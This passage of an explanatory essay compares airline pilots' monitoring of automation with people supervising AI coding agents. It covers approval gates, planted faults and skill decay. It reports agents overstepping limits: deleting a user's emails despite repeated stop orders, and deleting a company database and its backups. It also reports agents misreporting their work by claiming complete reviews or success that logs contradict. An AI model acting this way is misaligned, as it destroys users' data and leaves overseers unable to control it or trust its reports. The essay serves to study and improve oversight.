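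### Five agents and 100 minutes of reading

Researchers counted about 43 mode changes per flight between Amsterdam and London. Agents can produce far more for a person to check. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one person supervises five agents, each agent takes 60 consequential actions an hour, and reading one action takes 20 seconds:

5 × 60 × 20 seconds = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes of reading per hour

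A supervisor who did nothing else could read 180 of the 300 actions, or 60%. If they caught three-quarters of the mistakes they read, they would catch 45% of all mistakes. Better concentration could raise this to 60% at most. The backlog of unread actions would grow by 40 minutes of reading every hour, or more than five hours over an eight-hour day. Even three agents would fill the supervisor's whole hour.

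Twenty seconds is more than enough to read a command that runs tests, but far too little to find out whether another system uses any of eleven files. Software could reduce the load by screening out harmless actions. If it removed nine in ten actions, the supervisor would need only ten minutes an hour to review the rest, but would depend on the software to remove only harmless ones.

At this volume, the vigilance decrement matters less, because it describes people who watch for a long time while little happens. The finding that pilots missed far more callouts when they were occupied with something else matters more, because someone with five agents is nearly always occupied with one of the others. A person watching a single slow agent may still have long, quiet periods.

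Agents can also act faster than a person can intervene. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to do anything until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on his blog and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. She lost hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's incident monitor in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

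Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue working. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait. The agent had followed the same instruction on a small test inbox, which may have made her overconfident.

Yue noticed the problem while it was still happening, so watching more closely would have gained her a few minutes at most. She needed a way to stop the agent that did not depend on it reading and obeying a message, like the button pilots press to disconnect the autopilot.

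A crew that misses the top of descent can still correct the mistake a minute later, but an agent may have finished acting by then. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. On the flights Berman studied, crews caught most problems with the autopilot's control panel, probably because they could see the aircraft respond and still had time to act. This finding applies less well to agents, whose mistakes may be complete before anyone sees them.

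### Pausing, undoing and reviewing later

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while the crew look up a mode label, and an altitude callout is useless ten minutes late. Many agents can stop without causing any harm, and a programmer can often review their code the next morning and may still catch a mistake. Findings that depend on a short window for action therefore apply less strongly to supervising these agents.

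Bainbridge's concern about taking over from automation is also less pressing when supervising an agent. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly the aircraft immediately, perhaps with rusty skills, whereas a programmer can stop an agent, leave the files as they are and ask a colleague for help. The loss of skill still matters, because someone eventually has to understand and repair the work.

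People do not always check work better when they have more time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants could reread and rerun each function before handing it over, yet they missed most of the silent defects. The findings on complacency and poor understanding therefore still apply when people can review the work later.

Being able to undo mistakes can make up for some of these lapses. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command also removed the backups and led to a 30-hour outage. The cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also extended a policy of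 delaying deletions by 48 hours.

A delay like this protects customers even if nobody reads the command beforehand, but someone has to notice the problem within 48 hours, so it helps most with failures that are easy to see. PocketOS could hardly overlook an outage, but a company might not notice that its invoice script is missing until the end of the month, when the deleted copy could be gone. Later work may also depend on a mistake, which makes it harder to reverse.

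### One crew per aircraft, one person with many agents

An airliner has two pilots, while a single programmer may supervise five agents. The studies of cross-checking measure what a second person adds, so they do not apply to someone supervising alone, but they are relevant when a colleague reviews the finished work.

Rank also matters much less when supervising an agent. A first officer may be reluctant to correct a captain, but a programmer has no career reason to avoid contradicting an agent. A junior programmer may still hesitate to criticise an agent's code after a senior colleague has submitted it.

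The gauge-monitoring experiments become more relevant as one person supervises more agents, because people neglected the automated gauges only when they had other tasks, and each additional agent is another task. Mitchell and colleagues add that the supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the result and loses time by stopping to check. Pilots feel a similar pressure to arrive, which may help explain why crews continue unstable approaches.

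Software can help people keep track of several agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) used interviews with 14 developers to design an interface for this purpose, then tested it in a controlled study with 16 participants. With the interface, participants completed more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them. But some felt less familiar with the code when the software did the tracking, and participants did not always know how to steer an agent that needed their attention. Bainbridge described a similar loss of familiarity among operators of industrial plants.

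Developers also hand part of the supervision to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they delegated review most extensively. Agents handled routine checks, and developers kept some of the work, partly to maintain their own understanding. Delegating review leaves developers with less to read, but they then have to supervise the reviewing agents too.

An air traffic controller may be a better comparison than a pilot for someone supervising many agents, because a controller also divides attention among many aircraft. However, each airliner has its own crew, who can question a bad instruction, whereas an agent's user may be the only person who knows what the agent is doing.

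### Licences, rest, incident reports and personal danger

Becoming an airline captain takes about 15 years, including a degree and time as a co-pilot, and requires 1,500 logged flight hours, according to an article from MIT's aeronautics department, AeroAstro. Ong and colleagues report that the European Union also requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Duty limits restrict how long pilots can work without rest.

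Anyone with a subscription can start supervising an agent today and continue for as long as they like. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose participants were mostly experienced professionals, describe developers' oversight as a set of ad hoc practices that is still evolving.

The finding that people are unreliable monitors applies even more strongly to supervising agents. If trained and rested pilots miss routine checks, there is little reason to expect untrained supervisors with no limits on their hours to do better. The tasks are too different to estimate from pilots how often these supervisors would miss something. But expertise may also reduce attention, because a pilot who knows a procedure well can carry it out while thinking about something else, whereas a newcomer may have to concentrate.

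Pilots are also on board the aircraft they monitor. The danger evidently does not always keep them attentive, since the crew of Asiana flight 214 monitored poorly despite being at risk themselves. Someone supervising an agent usually risks only lost data or embarrassment, so low motivation could add to the problems researchers have found in cockpits. Skimming a small change that is easy to undo can also be sensible rather than complacent.

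Most of the deviations that researchers traced on Berman's flights had no discernible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard. An advisory committee to the FAA, the US regulator, similarly wrote in *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4* that monitoring errors happen every day but are mitigated. Air traffic controllers, alarms and a second pilot help limit the damage. An agent with permission to delete a database may have no comparable safeguards, so the cockpit finding is less reassuring for people who supervise agents.

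Aviation learned much of this from accident investigations and confidential reports. Ong and colleagues credit well-funded central institutions for this, and contrast them with medicine's more fragmented oversight. Agent incidents are reported even less systematically. Much of what the public knows about the OpenClaw and PocketOS cases comes from what Yue and the founder of PocketOS chose to post online.

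Agents are easier to study than pilots in one respect, because their software usually logs each command and result as text. Berman had to infer from the direction of a pilot's head whether the pilot had checked a switch. Researchers can compare an agent's account of its actions with the log, and several groups did so in 2026.

### Reports that do not match the work

Ong and colleagues explain that engineers designed aviation automation with explicit failure modes and standard alerts. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system, for example, when the crosswind exceeds a set maximum. A language model, by contrast, can give a wrong answer confidently, without any sign that it has reached its limits, and its explanation may not reflect valid reasoning.

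Automation with fixed logic can still confuse pilots. The VNAV button could start six different behaviours, and the Asiana crew did not realise they had set up their automation wrongly. A manual can list all six behaviours, but it cannot list every way an agent might misunderstand "clean up the old files". The finding that people misjudge automation they do not fully understand therefore applies more strongly to agents, but teaching supervisors a list of modes would help less.

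Pilots and supervisors also get their information from different sources. A pilot can check whether the autopilot is holding an altitude by reading the altimeter, which measures air pressure regardless of what the autopilot is doing. A supervisor checking what an agent did often reads the agent's own report.

These reports are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions and compared them with the logs. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went further than the evidence. A report counted even if it had only one such claim among many accurate ones, so the figure does not mean that 37% of the work was bad.

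The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user's pull request had not changed. Another reported that a repair was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old version. The tests and health checks were real, which made both reports more convincing.

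After a user challenged a claim, the agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes and an average of 12.7 minutes sorting out the problem. These cases include only mistakes that users noticed.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents' reporting under controlled conditions. They planted defects in collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and asked agents running on 12 models to review the files. The files were short enough for the models to process. An agent got credit for opening a file if it read even one line that appeared nowhere else.

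In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. Its report was misleading in 80% of those runs, because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The table shows how many planted defects the agents missed:

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |
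| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 77% |

The agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed the most defects, but they gave users a warning that agents falsely claiming completeness did not. Requiring agents to delegate some of the reading to other agents increased the number of files they opened, but did not make reports on incomplete reviews more honest. More capable models did not report incomplete reviews more honestly either.

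Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the problem. The 68% and 80% figures are therefore probably too high for everyday work. An AI model classified the reports, but software measured which files the agents had opened. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

*AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents, also identified nine final reports that the records did not support, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or only partial success. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim to have finished. The problem extends beyond programming. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on agents that write research papers, cites a benchmark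 in which about 80% of the cases inspected contained fabricated or invalid experimental results.

Training may contribute. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers sometimes reward work that looks finished without checking that it is. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and reported reducing them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models in the experiment were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

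The closest equivalent in a cockpit is a faulty sensor, such as the radio altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. Crews can usually compare it with other instruments. Similarly, Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic controllers who compare an AI system's alerts with flight records and warnings from ground staff.

Eye-tracking studies found that pilots can look at a mode label without understanding it. The problem is worse with agents, because a supervisor can read a report attentively, understand every word and still be misled about what happened. The log is the closest equivalent to an altimeter, because it records commands and results directly. It is often too long to read, but software can check reports against it. A detector built by Yang and colleagues to do this found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct.

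### An agent that can stop and ask

An autopilot can disconnect itself and sound a warning, but only an agent can ask what its supervisor meant, for example whether "old files" includes last month's invoices. If the agent asks at the right moments, the supervisor does not have to watch everything, and findings about long, uneventful monitoring apply less.

This only works if the agent recognises that it should ask. *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026), a report in the AI Incident Database, describes how that agent ran into a problem with login credentials during a routine task and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask for help. Yue had told her agent to wait for her decision, but it lost the instruction.

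The experiments on unannounced events matter more in such cases. Participants in Skitka's flight simulation often missed events that the automated aid did not announce. A supervisor who gets sensible questions from an agent all morning may similarly take its silence to mean that nothing needs a decision.

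## Cockpit practices proposed for supervising agents

Airlines use procedures to work around the limits of pilots' attention, and many of these procedures have counterparts in proposals for supervising AI agents. Few of the proposals have been tested in trials, and some of the cockpit procedures have less evidence behind them than their long use might suggest.

The practices are easier to compare on a single job. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its database of 200,000 customer records to a new system and assigns one engineer to supervise the agent. The agent has to study the old database, write a program that converts the records, rehearse on a copy, transfer the real records, switch the company's website to the new system, and delete the old database. The figures are invented.

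### Saving attention for the risky steps

Sumwalt and colleagues describe a US Airways programme that asked pilots to plan their work around "areas of vulnerability", the parts of a flight where poor monitoring is most dangerous, such as taxiing, climbing, descending and the last 1,000 feet before levelling off. Pilots were to stow charts, make announcements and program the computer at other times. In the last 1,000 feet, both pilots were to concentrate on whether the aircraft levelled off.

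The airline based this partly on a NASA study of 200 incident reports. Three-quarters of the monitoring errors happened during a climb, descent or approach, and 89% happened while a pilot was doing at least one other task. The reports don't include flights on which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how much riskier these moments are. Still, the 747 pilots in the simulator were busy with other tasks only 22% of the time, so monitoring errors are probably more common when pilots are doing something else as well.

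The airline also found that crews who briefed the approach after starting the descent made 1.6 times as many errors in the rest of the flight as crews who briefed it earlier. Late briefings may not have caused all of these errors, since a crew may brief late because the flight is already going badly. In 2002, the airline was still looking for a way to compare monitoring before and after the programme.

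Postponing other work should be easier for someone supervising an agent than for a pilot. A pilot usually cannot put off a call from a controller, but software can hold an agent at a risky step until its supervisor is free. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends grouping low-risk actions and pausing before the first consequential change. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software then blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person.

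For the database, the engineer's attention might be divided like this:

| Step | If it goes wrong | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Study the old database | Nothing has changed | Other work |
| Convert a rehearsal copy | The agent can discard the copy | Reviews the result once |
| Transfer the real records | The old database is still in use | Checks the result before the next step |
| Switch the website over | Customers notice at once | Watches throughout and does nothing else |
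| Delete the old database | The company may lose its only good copy | Approves it separately, weeks later |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* also says that a prompt should show an action's exact effect and the remaining alternatives. Before the last step, a good prompt would state that the command deletes all 200,000 original records, state whether a backup exists, and offer to keep the old database for another month. A prompt that only asked "Proceed with clean-up?" would give the engineer very little information.

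There is no direct evidence that this arrangement helps people catch more of an agent's mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for it theoretically, using a model in which reviewers tire as they receive more requests. In this model, sending reviewers more actions beyond a certain point makes the system less safe. The model did not involve human reviewers, so it cannot show where that point lies in practice. Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which fits the idea of asking for fewer, larger decisions.

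The table also covers only the risks that someone foresaw. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working on a routine task. The engineer should therefore withhold permission to delete anything in the old database until the final step, so that safety doesn't depend on the engineer watching at the right moment.

### Stating the expected result first

Before a manoeuvre, pilots can say what they expect and what would be a reason to stop. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), a leaflet from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), gives the example of a crew preparing to land in a strong, variable crosswind that could turn into a tailwind. They agree that the pilot monitoring will watch the tailwind and call out if it exceeds the aircraft's limit.

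IFALPA also describes a flight on which a similar agreement failed. The crew had agreed on what to watch but not on who would act. The pilot monitoring announced a tailwind above the limit and assumed that the pilot flying would decide what to do. The pilot flying did not hear the announcement and had expected the pilot monitoring to call for abandoning the landing.

The FAA recommends a related habit that it calls a reasonableness check. Pilots learn rough figures for what the computer should produce, so they can spot a gross error before using the result. If they find one, they can consult other sources when they have plenty of time, or choose something simpler and more conservative when they don't.

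Mitchell and colleagues propose that people supervising agents record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Before the transfer, the database engineer could write down three figures from the old system: 200,000 customers, $4.3 million in unpaid bills, and 62,000 customers who have agreed to marketing emails. The engineer would also tell the software to keep the website on the old system if any figure differed after the transfer.

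Suppose the old system recorded consent to marketing as "yes", "no" or blank, and 29,000 customers were blank because nobody had asked them. The new system accepts only "yes" or "no", and the agent's program turns every blank into "yes". All the records arrive and no field is empty, but the new system lists 91,000 people as having agreed to marketing. An engineer who had written down the expected total of 62,000 would see the mistake immediately, but 91,000 would look plausible to one who hadn't.

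This only works if the engineer thinks to count the consents, and most of the code reviewers failed to choose the right thing to check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompting people at important moments with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" That question might lead the engineer to ask what happened to the blanks.

NASA's small trials of training in expectations and questions support this practice in the cockpit. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of it with agents, and the closest test is not very encouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display that helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. However, the software supplied the list of requirements in that test, and people might check more carefully against expectations they had written themselves.

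### Breaks and changes of supervisor

US Airways allowed pilots to take turns monitoring during quiet periods, as long as they told each other when they were relaxing their watch. The FAA recommends that pilots give a short briefing on the state of the aircraft when they swap flying and monitoring roles.

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks for people supervising agents, shifts for long jobs, and rotation between different tasks or between working with and without AI. Such measures have an advantage in that they don't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired. But this is a position paper, and it does not test these remedies.

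Laboratory studies give some reason to expect a benefit, since people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. But the benefit may be small, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Changing supervisors also causes a problem, because the new person doesn't know what has been happening. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in up to half an hour early for this reason. If a second engineer takes over the database job, the first should explain which step the agent has reached, what the three expected figures are and how to stop the agent. Often it is simpler to let the agent wait. If the transfer finishes at two in the morning, the website can stay on the old system until the first engineer has slept.

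Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that an agent's work be approved by someone who does not benefit from its approval. An engineer who has promised to finish the move by Friday has a reason not to check the consent figures closely, so a colleague could make the final decision on whether to switch.

### Planting faults to see who notices

Instructors at US Airways occasionally made the simulator's automation fail in subtle ways, for example by not levelling off at the right altitude. Sumwalt and colleagues write that pilots would probably miss these failures in the first session and might miss them in the second, but by the third they usually understood why monitoring mattered and how to improve it. They also warn instructors not to overdo it, because pilots may feel harassed. The paper gives no detection rates, and pilots who have learned to expect tricks in a simulator may not be as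 watchful on an ordinary flight.

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could take a break, change tasks or receive more training. Canaries can also test the agent. For example, someone can ask it to summarise a file they have deleted and see whether it admits that it can't.

In the database job, a colleague could deliberately attach 300 delivery addresses to the wrong customers in the rehearsal copy to test whether the engineer notices the error during review. This would not affect any real customer.

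A fair test also has to include correct work, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine these two rates using a standard measure from psychology called *d′* ("d-prime"):

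*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct work rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who cannot tell good work from bad scores 0. The experts' rates give −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.13. Someone who caught more errors than the experts (60%) but rejected 30% of the correct work would score only 0.78, because they would be worse at telling errors from correct work.

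Measuring this takes many cases. Gan and Gan estimate that even a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases has a standard error of about 0.25, so the company would learn little about one engineer from a handful of planted faults in one database move. It would have to combine results from many jobs or reviewers.

The results also apply only to the kinds of error that were planted. If reviewers know that their scores count, they may learn to look for typical planted faults and neglect others. But planted faults can be useful training if people see their results. The code reviewers caught more defects after seeing theirs, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

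### Leaving routine checks to software

Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, although in the cockpit an automatic check can end up replacing the human one it was supposed to support, as the altitude chime did on the flights Berman watched. In the database job, for example, software can confirm that every customer number appears once in the new system and that each unpaid balance matches the old one. A person checking 200,000 customers at ten seconds per record would need more than 550 hours. There is also some evidence that software can do better than people at routine screening, since Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than its testers did.

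Bainbridge objects that someone then has to notice when the automatic check stops working. The engineer has to watch the checking software instead of the agent, and that software may be even more reliable than the agent and even duller to supervise. Gan and Gan mention an example from software development, where code can compile normally even though the tool that should have scanned it for problems failed to analyse it.

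The database comparison could fail in the same way. It might skip every customer whose name contains an accent and then report no differences. If it also had to report how many records it compared, the engineer would see that the total was below 200,000. The engineer could also plant a few wrong balances in the rehearsal copy and check whether the software finds them all.

These precautions partly address the objection by making a failed check easier to see. They don't help with a requirement that nobody turned into a check, such as what to do with blank consent fields. They also don't preserve the engineer's ability to check the records without the software.

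### Rules that require recent practice

Aviation treats some skills as perishable. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule, airline pilots may fly a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it, or in an approved simulator, within the previous 90 days. Pilots who fall short must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing using instruments in the lowest permitted visibility. The check pilot must certify that they are proficient and can require further manoeuvres.

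The rule covers the beginning and end of a flight, so a pilot can meet it while the autopilot does nearly everything in between. It does not test monitoring. The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines, without requiring them, to let pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on suitable scheduled flights.

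Three years later, the FAA had still not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). FAA officials estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm this. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged manual flying limited it to "low-threat" environments, in which its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew.

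Pilots' own reports of how much they practise are not enough to show whether their manual flying skills are adequate. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But their average scores on basic manual manoeuvres were below the FAA's standard.

Regulators still disagree about how much manual flying practice to encourage. The FAA's 2022 guidance supports flying entire departures and arrivals by hand, and sometimes whole flights, but advises against fixed quotas unless scientific evidence supports them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise on passenger flights. It also reports that some European airlines require full automation whenever possible, while others encourage pilots to switch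 it off below a certain altitude.

Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the accompanying thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. Supervising an agent depends almost entirely on thinking skills, so an equivalent rule for supervisors may have to require more than a few repetitions every three months.

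Rules are stricter in nuclear power, where a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people supervising AI agents regularly do the underlying work without AI, but cite no trial showing how much practice is enough.

### Skill as a stock that runs down

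Gan and Gan offer a way to think about how much practice an organisation needs. They treat its skill at checking as a stock. Part of the stock disappears in each period, and practice and training add to it:

next period's skill = surviving skill + new skill from practice and training

In one illustration, 15% of the skill disappears each period, and the organisation's automatic checker is unavailable 20% of the time. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for by weighing their cost against the harm from missed errors.

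The model measures both the staff's skill and the checker's contribution in units of *d′* squared, so they can simply be added together. People without special training start with 0.25. The table compares an organisation that has a weaker checker with one that has a stronger checker, after a long period in which the checker has worked normally:

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
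| Checker's contribution | 2.25 | 16 |
| Staff's remaining skill | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

When the stronger checker works, the total is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73. When it fails, the total falls to 0.73 and detection drops to 21.5%.

The organisation lets its staff's skill decline because skill adds little while the stronger checker is working. By the model's formula, raising that skill from 0.48 to 5.12 would increase detection from about 53% to 87% with the weaker checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the stronger one. Practice costs as much as before but prevents far fewer errors in normal times, so the organisation drops routine practice and keeps only a little cheap training.

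The model assumes that nobody is careless and that the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Over the long run, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the stronger checker, compared with 15.0% with the weaker one. But during interruptions, it misses 41.3% with the stronger checker, compared with 23.0% with the weaker one.

The result depends on assuming that human skill adds information even while the checker works, and that a better checker makes this information less valuable. If skill mattered only when the checker fails, improving the checker would not by itself reduce the reason to maintain skill. Some tools may make expertise more valuable, for example by raising questions that only an expert can answer. The percentages are therefore not predictions, and Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration. Real evidence of declining skill,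 such as the study of endoscopists, does not show that this mechanism caused the decline.

The model is still useful for judging a company's claim that its staff can take over if an automatic check fails. Promising to retrain them afterwards is not enough. If 10% of skill disappears each period and retraining takes four periods to have an effect, the company must start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs to avoid falling short before the retraining helps. In the meantime, the company could tell reviewers to reject more work. Accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5% would raise the second organisation's initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

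Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to checking work. People would have to do a minimum amount of checking without the tool, take regular tests, and practise under supervision if they fell below the minimum. Every few months, the database engineer could check a sample of converted records by hand, without the comparison software, with planted errors among them. The company could then set the amount of practice by how many errors the engineer catches. The FAA could not do this because it did not know how much pilots practised.

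How much skill the company needs to keep in reserve depends on whether the work can wait. If the comparison software fails before the website switches to the new system, the company can leave the old system running until someone repairs the software, and the engineer may never have to check 200,000 records unaided. If the software fails after the switch, new orders are already arriving in the new system, and the company needs someone who can find the errors without the software.
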